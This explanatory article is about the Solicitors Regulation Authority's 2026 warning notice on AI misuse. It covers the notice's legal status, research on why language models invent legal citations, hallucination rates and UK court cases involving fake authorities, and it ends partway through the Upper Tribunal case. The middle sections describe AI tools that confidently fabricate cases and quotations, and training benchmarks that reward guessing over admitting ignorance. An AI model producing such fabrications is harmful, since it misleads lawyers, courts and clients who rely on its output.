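# The Solicitors Regulation Authority's 2026 warning on the misuse of AI

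## What did the Solicitors Regulation Authority publish, and how binding is it?

On 17 August 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors and their firms in England and Wales, published the warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026). In a warning notice, the SRA flags a risk and explains how its existing rules apply to it. The SRA was concerned that some lawyers had relied on false material from AI tools, such as court cases that do not exist, and that this material had reached courts and clients. It was also concerned that others had entered confidential client information into AI tools without proper safeguards. The SRA received 42 reports of potential misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026).

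The notice applies to every firm and individual that the SRA regulates, including solicitors in law firms, solicitors who work in-house for a company or public body, and foreign lawyers on the SRA's register. The SRA also reminds managers and employees of law firms, whether or not they are lawyers, that they need to understand their duties of confidentiality.

### The regulator, the Law Society and the tribunal

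The legal profession in England and Wales has two main branches. Solicitors advise clients, draft documents and run cases day to day. Barristers specialise in arguing cases in court and giving opinions on difficult points of law, usually on a solicitor's instructions. Their work overlaps more than it once did, but the SRA still regulates solicitors and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers. Both regulators can have authority over a barrister who works in a solicitors' firm, as the SRA acknowledges in its enforcement strategy. This is presumably why the SRA describes the notice as likely to be relevant to "other authorised persons" in the firms it regulates.

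People outside the profession often confuse the SRA with the Law Society, which represents solicitors. The Law Society formally holds regulatory functions too, but delegates them to the SRA, as a Lexis+ practice note explains in connection with money laundering. The Law Society still advises solicitors, and has told them, for example, that they are accountable when they use AI systems (Law360, *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*). It cannot discipline a solicitor who ignores that advice, but the SRA can if the solicitor has also broken one of the SRA's rules.

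The SRA investigates and can issue rebukes, impose fines up to a limit and attach conditions to a solicitor's right to practise. It refers the most serious cases to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal (SDT), which is independent of the SRA. Only the SDT can strike a solicitor off the roll (the official list of solicitors) or fine a solicitor or traditional law firm above a set level. *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (Rose, 2026) reports that a registered foreign lawyer lost his right to practise after using misleading AI-generated quotes and citations in his own defence before the tribunal.

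The SRA describes its remit as England and Wales in *How we make decisions and the criteria we apply*. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own courts and legal professions, and the Law Society of Scotland and the Law Society of Northern Ireland regulate solicitors there. The notice is therefore not addressed to solicitors practising in Scottish or Northern Irish firms. Much of the press coverage loosely described the SRA as a UK regulator, including *UK Legal Regulator Raises AI Misuse Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026), *UK lawyers warned of AI risks and obligations by legal profession regulator* (MLex, 2026) and *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors* (Dino, 2026).

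### Standards without methods

The notice makes sense only in the context of the SRA's rulebook, most of which dates from a rewrite finished in 2018. The rulebook's highest-level rules are seven Principles. *Annex A the new rules* (2018) lists them: solicitors uphold the rule of law and the proper administration of justice, uphold public trust in the profession, act with independence, act with honesty, act with integrity, encourage equality, diversity and inclusion, and act in the best interests of each client. Where two Principles conflict, those that protect the wider public interest take precedence over an individual client's interests, so a solicitor could not defend an invented citation by arguing that it helped the client.

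Two Codes of Conduct sit below the Principles. The Code for Solicitors covers personal conduct, such as competence, candour towards the court and confidentiality. The Code for Firms covers systems, such as how a firm supervises its staff and who is accountable when supervision fails. The SRA stated in its *Application for the approval of regulatory arrangements* (2018) that the Principles and Codes are "equally enforceable" and that it can rely on either without the other. The Principles also apply to a solicitor's private life, while the Codes apply only to practice.

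Since 2011 the SRA has described itself as an outcomes-based regulator, meaning that it sets standards and lets firms decide how to meet them. The October 2011 version of its Handbook marked the start of this approach but kept the length of the older style, at more than 600 pages. The 2018 rewrite cut the parts it covered by nearly three quarters. Under this approach, the SRA has no list of approved AI tools and no fixed procedure for checking a chatbot's work. In the notice, the SRA leaves firms free to choose their AI tools and change how they work, as long as they meet its standards.

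That freedom also creates uncertainty. Some of the lawyers who responded to the SRA's consultation on the new Codes objected to "imprecise" words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate". The SRA replied that what is appropriate depends on the circumstances and that the solicitor or firm involved will usually be the best judge. In the 2026 notice, the SRA also wants "appropriate" contractual, technical and organisational safeguards around client data. A firm can choose its safeguards, but it cannot be certain that it chose well until the SRA reviews them. Under paragraph 7.2 of the Code for Solicitors, the individual lawyer must be able to justify the choice.

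### What is in the notice

The SRA defines AI as technology that can "operate with a degree of autonomy", meaning it can produce outputs that nobody explicitly determined or programmed in advance. Its examples include visual perception, speech recognition and the analysis of information. Generative AI is the subset that generates new outputs, such as text, code, images, audio or video, and includes chatbots that write a summary or a draft in response to a user's prompt. The SRA uses "hallucinations" to mean cases, references or seemingly factual assertions that an AI tool generates with no basis in fact and that may look convincing.

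Both definitions cover more than the fake cases in the headlines. A made-up fact in a letter of advice counts as a hallucination, as does a made-up judgment. Because speech recognition counts as AI, the SRA's concern about confidentiality plausibly extends to a service that transcribes client meetings, even if it generates no text of its own.

The SRA then describes the problems it has observed. Senior judges have reported potential breaches of its Code, and several solicitors have reported themselves after relying on AI tools that produced inaccurate or misleading content. The SRA also knows that people have entered confidential client information into public AI tools. It gives no figures for these problems in the notice. It cites court judgments in support, chiefly the High Court's 2025 decision in *Ayinde*, on false citations, and a 2026 decision of the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration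 appeals, on both false citations and confidentiality.

The warning lists harms to clients who get bad advice, to the courts and to the reputation of solicitors. It is most concrete about the courts, where judges have had to order additional evidence and hold further hearings to investigate documents they found suspicious, which delays other people's cases.

The two longest parts of the notice cover accuracy and confidentiality. The SRA says that AI has no separate legal personality, so responsibility for accuracy stays with the solicitor who uses the output, whoever supervises that solicitor, and the firm. Lawyers should be sure that each case they cite to a court is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and supports the argument. The SRA also warns that both paid and free tools may lack the necessary confidentiality protections, and that careless use may permanently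 destroy the client's right to keep legal advice secret. It adds a paragraph warning in-house solicitors that their employer's AI tools may not be designed for legal work, and that the employer's interest in spreading the use of AI might conflict with their professional duties.

The SRA then lists the rules it has in mind: five of the seven Principles, twelve paragraphs of the Code for Solicitors and seven of the Code for Firms. It says the list is incomplete, and the body of the notice cites further provisions, including the duty of a firm's compliance officer for legal practice (COLP) to take all reasonable steps to see that the firm follows the SRA's rules. The list omits the Principles on independence and on equality, diversity and inclusion. The second omission is a little surprising, since bias is a well-known weakness of AI systems and the SRA names it as a key risk in an earlier report,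 which it summarises at the end of the notice. The SRA probably confined itself to risks that, in its words, "have come to our attention", so the notice should not be read as a full survey of what can go wrong when a law firm uses AI.

### What legal force it has

The SRA says the notice is there to help solicitors and firms understand their obligations and how to comply with them. It adds, "We will have regard to it when exercising our regulatory functions." Near the end, the SRA warns that those who "fail to have proper regard" to the notice are "at risk of disciplinary action".

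Ignoring the notice is probably not an offence in itself, although the harder sentence could suggest that it is when read alone. In the next sentence, the SRA says that it can and will act where it finds evidence that solicitors, firms or their employees contravene "our rules", and the notice is not one of those rules. The SRA made the Principles under section 31 of the Solicitors Act 1974. The Legal Services Board (LSB), which oversees the legal regulators, then had to approve the Principles and Codes before they could take effect. The LSB's *Summary of Decision* (2018) records that it granted the application in full. Guidance does not go through this process. In its 2018 application, the SRA told the LSB that it was not seeking approval for its guidance, because guidance documents "are not regulatory arrangements", and that the guidance would create no new ones.

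The notice contains no rules, but it can affect how seriously the SRA treats a breach of existing ones. Suppose a solicitor files a written argument in October 2026 that cites a case a chatbot made up. The charge would have to rest on the Principles or the Code, perhaps on paragraph 1.4, which forbids misleading the court, or on paragraph 3.2, which requires a competent service. Under its enforcement strategy, the SRA generally takes no action where a poor outcome is solely the result of a genuine mistake, but it may act where the failure comes from a lack of knowledge that the person "should or could reasonably be expected to have acquired". It also expects everyone it regulates to be familiar with its explanatory guidance. Saying that she had no idea chatbots invent cases was already a weak plea before August. It now counts against her, because she would be admitting that she missed a warning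 from her own regulator, which the SRA also told the profession to read in the September 2026 issue of its newsletter.

A solicitor who never reads the notice, but does not mislead a court or expose a client's confidential information, has broken no rule, and it is hard to see what the SRA could charge them with. The SRA also does not promise that a firm that follows the notice will be safe from investigation.

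The status line commits only the SRA. The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal decides for itself whether a solicitor has broken the rules, and it sets penalties using its own *Guidance Note on Sanction 11th Edition* (2025), which bases seriousness on culpability, harm, and aggravating and mitigating factors. A tribunal would probably treat a published warning as relevant to culpability, but it could still disagree with the SRA about what a paragraph of the Code requires.

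That possibility matters because some of the notice goes further than the text of the Codes. Most of the sentences with "must" are based on a numbered paragraph or a court's judgment, while most of those with "should" are the SRA's own elaboration. For instance, paragraph 6.3 obliges solicitors to keep clients' affairs confidential unless the law or the client allows disclosure. The advice that client data should stay in a secure environment, and should not train an AI model without explicit authorisation, is the SRA's view of what that paragraph means for software. There are exceptions (the SRA writes that in-house lawyers "must" take particular care with AI, but cites no rule for it), but the wording is a fair guide to where a lawyer could dispute the SRA's position. The SRA has formally added no duty, but it has told firms how it will interpret the existing ones, and most firms will not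 want to be the first to test that interpretation.

### Warning notice or guidance?

Many reports called the document guidance. Cox (2026), in *‘Shocked it has taken them so long’*, collected lawyers' views on "the SRA's new AI guidance", and the Law Society Gazette wrote of "a warning notice and guidance". Local Government Lawyer instead called it a reminder of professional obligations, which is close to how the SRA describes such documents. When the SRA issued a warning notice on immigration work, it said the notice should "act as a reminder that our rules are clear", as Legal News Wales reported.

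"Guidance" is an acceptable description of the warning notice's legal status. *Annex B* (2018), a set of sample documents the SRA attached to its 2018 application, is headed "Examples of guidance" and includes a warning notice on solicitors who let clients use the firm's client account as a bank. The SRA's website also separates its rules and regulations from its guidance, warning notices and case studies, which it groups together. The SRA labels most items in that second group by type, and its guidance index labels *Misuse of AI* a "Warning notice".

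The AI warning notice differs little in law from ordinary guidance. The SRA's *Effective supervision* guidance, which it expanded in June 2026 to address AI, as the New Law Journal reported, has the same line about the SRA having regard to the document when it regulates. So does its earlier warning notice on *Strategic Lawsuits against Public Participation (SLAPPs)*, abusive claims meant to silence critics. The supervision guidance also states that it sets no new standards or requirements beyond legislation and the SRA's current rules. The AI notice lacks that sentence, which would have been helpful there too. At the end of the notice, the SRA makes a similar point, that existing professional obligations apply whatever tools a lawyer uses.

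The supervision guidance and the AI notice differ mainly in purpose and tone. The guidance is largely practical, with suggestions the SRA has heard from firms, such as peer review of senior lawyers' work, and advice on how large a sample of a junior's files a supervisor should read. The AI notice has much less practical advice and much more about court cases and consequences. The wording of the threat of disciplinary action also varies between warning notices. Crowe's *SRA clarifies rules on use of client account as a banking facility* quotes the notice on client accounts, under which failure to have proper regard to it was "likely to lead to disciplinary action". For criminal lawyers who were boycotting legal aid work, failure to comply "may lead" to it, according to Legal Futures' *SRA issues warning notice to criminal lawyers over legal aid boycott*. In the AI notice, users of AI are "at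 risk" of it. It is hard to tell whether the SRA grades these phrases deliberately, so it would be unwise to draw firm conclusions from them.

The SRA's 2011 Code contained "indicative behaviours", examples of how a firm might show that it was meeting the required outcomes. The SRA left them out of the new Codes in 2018, after early feedback that many firms found their status confusing and read them as rigid requirements. The safeguards in the AI notice are easy to misread in the same way. A firm may protect its clients' information by other means, provided that it can explain to the SRA why those means were good enough.

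## Why do AI tools invent legal authorities, and how often does it reach the courts?

The false cases that worry the SRA come from the normal operation of large language models, the software behind ChatGPT and most other AI tools that write text. Developers train a model on a vast body of writing, adjusting it until it gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. The trained model then writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word or part of a word to the text.

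If a solicitor asks a model with no search tool for a case on a landlord's duty to repair, the answer will probably contain two names joined by "v", a year, an abbreviation for a court or law report series, and a number. This form is so regular that a model reproduces it easily, and the details it fills in usually suit the subject. Nothing in the process checks that a court ever decided such a case. The name and number of a famous case appear together so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is also the correct one. An obscure case may appear there once or not at all, but the model still produces a citation in the same form.

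*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argued that this happens even if the training text contains no mistakes. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They compared writing a true statement with the apparently easier job of sorting true statements from false ones. Any model can be used for sorting, by labelling a statement "true" when the model gives it a high enough probability. They proved that, apart from two corrections that are often small, a model's rate of false output is at least twice its rate of sorting mistakes.

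Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Case citations are probably similar, since knowing that a case concerned a leaking roof doesn't help a model work out the page of the law reports on which the judgment begins. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) fits this explanation. A law graduate checked the sources in exam answers by several older models and found that 66.9% of the precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of the statutes. Legal writing repeats the wording of a statute far more often than it cites most individual cases.

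### Why training rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is avoidable, since a model could answer "I don't know" whenever it lacked the information. Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to make them more truthful. But they judge the results largely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more, on average, than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

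They propose telling the model to answer only above a stated level of confidence, *t*, and deducting *t*/(1−*t*) points for each mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so the same guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose eight points on average. A related problem is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent, confident ones to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

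Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested how models behave when a legal question exceeds what they can recall. They gave 21 models legal problems drawn from 1,000 real American judgments, with no database to consult, and asked for the authorities the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100, though these scores understate performance because a genuine and relevant case counted as a miss if the court had not cited it. More worryingly, for 20 of the 21 models, over 94% of the low-scoring answers still named a specific case or citation. They had told the models to list authorities directly, which must have encouraged this. When they instead told the models to admit uncertainty, the models confidently invented fewer authorities, but the citations they still gave were no more accurate. Adding "do not make up cases" to a prompt is therefore unlikely to help a solicitor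 much.

### What a web search or legal database changes

Many tools now search the web or a legal database for relevant passages, add them to the user's question, and have the model write an answer from the combined text. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It helps because the model can copy a real citation instead of composing one, and the user often gets a link to the source. But the search may miss the leading case or find one that a higher court has since overruled. The model also still writes by predicting likely text, so it may misstate a passage or add a citation that the search never returned.

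Some companies nevertheless marketed their early legal research products as free of hallucinations. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* describes how researchers at Stanford University tested several of them in 2024. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in an earlier study. Those products are now too old to be much of a guide to what a firm would buy today.

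In a more recent test, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) put 950 questions to a range of models in multi-turn conversations and checked whether the sources they cited supported their claims. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time. Law was one of four subjects, and the researchers chose hard questions, so an ordinary legal query probably carries a lower risk. Lawyers also misuse specialist legal tools. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions a US federal court that, in October 2026, reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from an AI tool on Westlaw, a major subscription database, without confirming them.

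Searching the open web is also unreliable because the web now contains a good deal of AI output. A blog post by guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, quotes a Guardian report on a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, a lawyer can pick up a false authority without opening a chatbot. Court decisions may also spread false citations. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, quotes a tribunal that left the names of suspected fake cases out of its published decision because it feared that AI tools would absorb them and cite them again.

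### The kinds of false citation

The best-known error is citing a case that does not exist. In a closely related error, the reference is real but belongs to another case. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives an example in which a model paired the name "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas" with the volume and page number of an unrelated case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lawyer can detect either error by looking up the reference and checking the case name.

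A third kind of error is a false quotation from a real case. Doughty Street Chambers, a London barristers' chambers, reported on a UK Intellectual Property Office decision involving a document that cited only real cases but included three "quotes" that did not appear in them. Large firms have also made this kind of error. UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) covers a case in which a letter from Pinsent Masons put false wording before the court, which the judge thought was likely to be an AI hallucination. Searching the judgment for the exact words normally exposes this kind of error.

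The hardest error to catch is a real case, correctly named and referenced, that does not support the point. Searching a database won't expose the error, because the citation details are correct. Somebody has to read the judgment and check whether the court's decision supports the sentence in the draft. A quick look may falsely reassure them, since cases on the same subject use much the same vocabulary. The status of the passage also matters. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a dissenting judgment cannot support the same kind of claim as a controlling statute, even if the draft quotes it perfectly.

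AI checkers struggle here too. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from American court documents and spoiled some, either by substituting an unrelated case or by changing only the page number. He gave fourteen model set-ups the sentence and the text of the cited source, and asked whether the source supported the sentence. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in lawyers' briefs, often accepting the citation because the page dealt with the right topic. The most cautious model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly flagged only 4% of the good citations in court opinions but missed almost two thirds of the wrong pages.

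A wrong page number is an artificial stand-in for a misdescribed case, and Verma does not claim that AI tools make this exact mistake. Liu and colleagues came closer to real misdescriptions by altering the stated holdings in extracts from real briefs and adding AI-written summaries. Their most thorough checker, which used GPT-5 and could search legal databases, found 83% of the misdescribed cases and 95% of the altered quotations. It found only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Only about 41% of the passages it flagged were errors, so a lawyer relying on it would spend much of the time rechecking good citations.

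### How often the tools get it wrong

Liu and colleagues also tested whether newer models invent fewer cases. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models, dating from late 2023 to late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener, a free database of American judgments, and Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document and drew on less famous cases, which take longer to check.

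The researchers counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name did not match the reference, so they treat their rates as a lower bound. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) suggests how much such a count can miss. It tested 15 models and covers 5,140 citations of legal provisions. Only 1.6% of the provisions did not exist, but another 45.2% were real provisions that did not support the claim. A lawyer who checked only that each source existed would have missed nearly all the errors. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for the weakest model. Colombian law relies more on codes than English law does, so the exact proportions may not carry over.

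Measured hallucination rates also depend on the database used to check citations. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) states in its full title that coverage "determines reported LLM hallucination rates in law". Liu and colleagues saw this effect when Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 132 genuine citations that were missing from CourtListener and flagged 65.9% of them as false.

AI tools do better in some comparisons with lawyers. The testing company Vals AI put 200 American legal questions to ChatGPT, three specialist tools and a group of lawyers for *VLAIR*, its legal research study from October 2025. An answer counted as accurate only if it contained nothing incorrect. Xira reports accuracy of 80% for ChatGPT, 79% to 81% for the specialist tools and 71% for the lawyers. Lawyers evidently make plenty of mistakes without AI, but Liu and colleagues note that invented authorities were rare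 before language models. A court will probably forgive a weak reading of a real case more readily than a citation to an invented one.

Even a low error rate adds up over a long document. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of a tool's citations are false and that the errors are independent, meaning that one false citation makes another no more or less likely. The chance that a single citation is sound is 0.98, and the chance that all 30 citations in a document are sound is 0.98 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 0.55. The chance of at least one false citation is therefore about 45%. In general, for an error rate *p* and *n* citations:

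chance of at least one false citation = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At the two ChatGPT error rates above, 1.23% and 6.57%, the same document would have a 31% or an 87% chance of containing a false case. Bringing that risk below 1% would require an error rate of roughly one citation in 3,000. Real errors probably cluster, for instance where the law is obscure, so at the same average rate fewer documents would contain an error, but those that did would contain several. Checking changes the risk far more. If a lawyer caught 95% of the false citations at the 2% rate, the chance of at least one remaining would drop from 45% to about 3%.

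### How many cases the courts have seen

Matthew Lee, a barrister at Doughty Street Chambers, keeps the main tracker of UK cases. He had found 12 incidents by August 2025, 24 by late November 2025 and 76 by early September 2026. The total reached 100 on 28 October 2026, as Lee (2026) reported in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

That total includes suspected and disputed errors as well as confirmed ones, and Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. He counts research entries, which may not all be separate judgments. On his provisional figures, 64% of the entries involve litigants in person, meaning people or companies without a lawyer (he includes lawyers who represent themselves). Only 18% involve lawyers or law-firm teams, and the other 18% are mixed or unclear. The tracker also covers Scotland and includes barristers, so the number of entries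 that concern solicitors regulated by the SRA must be smaller still.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism used a different method, searching published judgments, and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Its search also covered undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools, such as a police officer who used Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement.

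The largest collection is the worldwide database of Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Charlotin is stricter than Lee and generally includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. Most of his cases involve people without lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). In October 2026, about two thirds were from the United States, according to figures Vaquill (2026) took from the database. Charlotin attributes his strong American coverage to easier access to court information, so the database is a poor basis for comparing countries.

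Neither collection can show whether AI tools are becoming more or less accurate, because nobody knows how many court documents people prepare with AI. If the number of such documents rose from 1,000 to 5,000 in a year while the share containing a fake case fell from 2% to 1%, the number of affected documents would still rise from 20 to 50. Use of AI has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students on summer placements at firms used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier, and Law360 UK's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* describes a surge of long and often meritless challenges. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to fake cases, and the people who keep the trackers receive more tips. But the trackers miss errors that nobody noticed or that never appeared in a published decision.

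The number of cases worldwide may now be falling. Robert gives Charlotin's count as 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Some of the decline probably reflects a delay in finding cases. The four quarters total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025. If the counts for recent quarters grow in the same way, much of the decline could disappear.

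Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the fall, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, wrote that the trends "will not self-correct as models improve", but the newest ChatGPT model in their comparison dates from late 2025. Charlotin may well be right about invented cases, which better models and a simple search can reduce. His database is much weaker evidence about real cases that a model has misdescribed, because he can count an error only if a court notices it.

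## Which court cases does the notice rest on?

The SRA cites five court decisions in the notice. It uses the oldest, *Brett v Solicitors Regulation Authority* (2014), only to show how seriously the courts treat lawyers who mislead them. The other four concern AI. Two of these each dealt with two separate incidents, making six in all. The tribunal case that Rose reported in September 2026 is not among them. In five of the six incidents, a judge or a judge's assistant seems to have found the problem by looking up a reference. In the other, the opposing side found it first.

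### Five invented cases in a housing claim

Frederick Ayinde brought a judicial review, a claim that a public body has acted unlawfully, against the London Borough of Haringey. The council had decided that he had no priority need for housing, and had not given him temporary accommodation while it reviewed that decision. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, acted for him. Its chief executive, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, supervised a paralegal on the case. The law centre instructed Sarah Forey, a pupil (trainee) barrister, to draft the claim.

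Forey cited five cases that do not exist. The fullest account of this is the High Court's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which lawyers shorten to *Ayinde*. One of the five, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. Forey also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 requires a council to provide accommodation during a review, but the Act says only that it "may".

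The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the cases, and two weeks later that they did not exist. The law centre repeatedly asked Forey for copies. She sent none and drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain it. Amadigwe approved the reply after asking for "I" and "me" to become "we". The council then applied for a wasted costs order, which makes a lawyer pay costs caused by their misconduct or negligence.

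Mr Justice Ritchie heard that application in April 2025 and gave the first ruling, the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde -v- The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). He recorded Forey's explanation that she kept a box of photocopied cases and a list summarising them, and had dragged *El Gendi* from the list into her document. He rejected this because the case did not exist and so could not have been photocopied, but he could not tell whether she had used AI. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and required a referral to both their regulators.

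### The Hamid jurisdiction

The case then went to a hearing under the Hamid jurisdiction, named after a 2012 immigration case. Under this jurisdiction, the High Court uses its inherent power to regulate its own procedures and to enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. The hearing is about the lawyers' conduct, and the original dispute may already be over. Ayinde, for instance, had his accommodation by the time Ritchie heard the costs application.

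On 12 May 2025 Mr Justice Linden, the judge who considers these referrals first, sent *Ayinde* and a second case, *Al-Haroun*, to Dame Victoria Sharp, the President of the King's Bench Division. She and Mr Justice Johnson heard the two cases together. The heading of her order, the High Court's *Alharoun -v- Qatar National Bank; and Ayinde -v- London Borough of Hackney* (2025), names the wrong council, and an Upper Tribunal judge later repeated the error while telling a solicitor to read the case. Such errors are fairly harmless because the case number still leads to the right judgment.

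Forey told the two judges that she had not used AI for her research. In a second statement, filed the evening before the hearing, she said she might have relied on summaries in Google or Safari search results without realising that AI had written them. She had deleted her list of cases on the advice of a senior member of her chambers. She maintained that the legal principles were sound and that real cases supported them. Her side compared the mistake to putting the wrong label on a tin with the right contents.

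The High Court thought this missed the point. Forey could have checked the cases on the National Archives' website or in the library of her Inn of Court. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used generative AI and untruthfully denied it, but they did not decide which. They referred her to the Bar Standards Board. They also considered the threshold for contempt proceedings met, but decided not to start any.

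Amadigwe's law centre relied on specialist barristers and did not check their citations, and it had not occurred to him that one might cite cases that did not exist. The court accepted that he had not deliberately misled anyone, but still referred him to the SRA. It wanted the SRA to consider at least what he did after the council's letters arrived and how he had satisfied himself that Forey was competent to do the work. The court cleared the paralegal completely, because she had passed everything to Amadigwe or Forey and followed his instructions.

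### A solicitor who relied on his client's research

In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company over a financing agreement. His solicitor was Abid Hussain of Primus Solicitors, a Manchester immigration firm according to Law360's *Bar Council Flags AI Pitfalls After High Court Rebuke*. Mrs Justice Dias had given the defendants more time to file evidence, and Al-Haroun applied to set that order aside.

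Dias dismissed the application in May 2025 and attached a schedule that a judicial assistant had prepared. It listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them, did not support the argument or had nothing to do with the subject. One of the fake decisions was attributed to Dias herself. Law360 attributes all 18 to Hussain's witness statement, but Dias was also concerned about Al-Haroun's own statement and the correspondence with the court.

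Al-Haroun took the blame. He had found the citations with public AI tools, legal search engines and other websites, and had trusted them completely. Hussain admitted using this research without checking it. His barrister conceded that the conduct "could not be worse", but said in mitigation that Hussain had no idea the citations were false, and that another barrister had seen the documents and advised against the application without noticing anything wrong with them.

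The High Court accepted the first point, since nobody trying to deceive Dias would have cited a fake decision attributed to her. That ruled out contempt, but the judges still found a "lamentable failure" to check. They held that a lawyer is not entitled to rely on a lay client for the accuracy of citations in documents the lawyer puts before the court. Hussain had already reported himself to the SRA, and the judges referred him as well. They did not refer the other barrister, who had put nothing before the court.

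### Paragraph 29

The SRA relies most on paragraph 29 of the judgment. The court said there that a lawyer who places false citations before a court has probably breached at least one professional duty, whether the cause was unchecked AI or something else. It concluded that it is therefore "likely to be appropriate" for the court to refer that lawyer to the regulator.

The judges could deal with Forey without deciding where her five cases came from, because the cause does not matter. A lawyer therefore gains little by denying that they used AI, and a false denial creates a much worse problem.

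Paragraph 29 is part of the judges' wider guidance on how a court should respond. In paragraph 24, they listed factors such as how the false material reached the court, how much time and money it wasted, and whether the lawyer gave an "immediate, full and truthful explanation". In paragraph 31, they added that public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

### Two immigration lawyers before the Upper Tribunal

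Despite the publicity around *Ayinde*, the Upper Tribunal, which has its own version of the Hamid jurisdiction, saw a considerable increase in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025. Three of its judges dealt with two examples in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). The "UK" in the case name is an anonymous appellant.

Tahir Mohammed, of TMF Immigration Lawyers, cited a Court of Appeal case called *Horleston* in an application for permission to appeal. No such case exists, and the reference number he gave belongs to a dispute about equal pay. When the tribunal asked for an explanation, Mohammed blamed human error and stated "unequivocally" that nobody had used a tool such as ChatGPT to draft the document. After checking his browsing history he was less sure, and at the hearing his best guess was that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident.

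The judges tried Google's AI themselves. When they asked about *Horleston* in slightly different ways, they got several different panels that had supposedly decided it. All were plausible, since the judges named were sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time. The experiment supports Mohammed's guess, and it is also a warning for firms that think banning ChatGPT has kept AI out.

Mohammed practised at TMF as an immigration adviser regulated by the Immigration Advice Authority, but he was also a solicitor who did consultancy work for another firm. He reported himself to both regulators the day before the hearing. The tribunal therefore did not refer him, but said it would otherwise have done so.

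The second lawyer, Zubair Rasheed of City Law Practice, fared much worse. His firm had asked for a judicial review on behalf of Fiza Munir, a Pakistani graduate whom the Home Office had refused permission to stay. The grounds ran to twenty single-spaced pages. The Home Office complained that they contained misleading statements, but Judge Blundell was troubled that he could not find four of the authorities as cited. One looked like a garbled version of one of his own decisions, with the wrong court and a ruling he had never made.

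Blundell ordered the firm's COLP to name the author, and the COLP turned out to be Rasheed. He named Waheed Malik, whom he described as a part-time trainee working under his supervision. He said that Malik had relied on an old template, blogs and personal notes, and that his own checks had lapsed while he was caring for his sick mother. The account came apart at the hearing:

- Malik was not a trainee solicitor. Rasheed now called him a "very junior caseworker" and, when the judges pressed him, revealed that Malik was his brother.
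- The medical evidence concerned August 2025, but the firm had filed the case in June.
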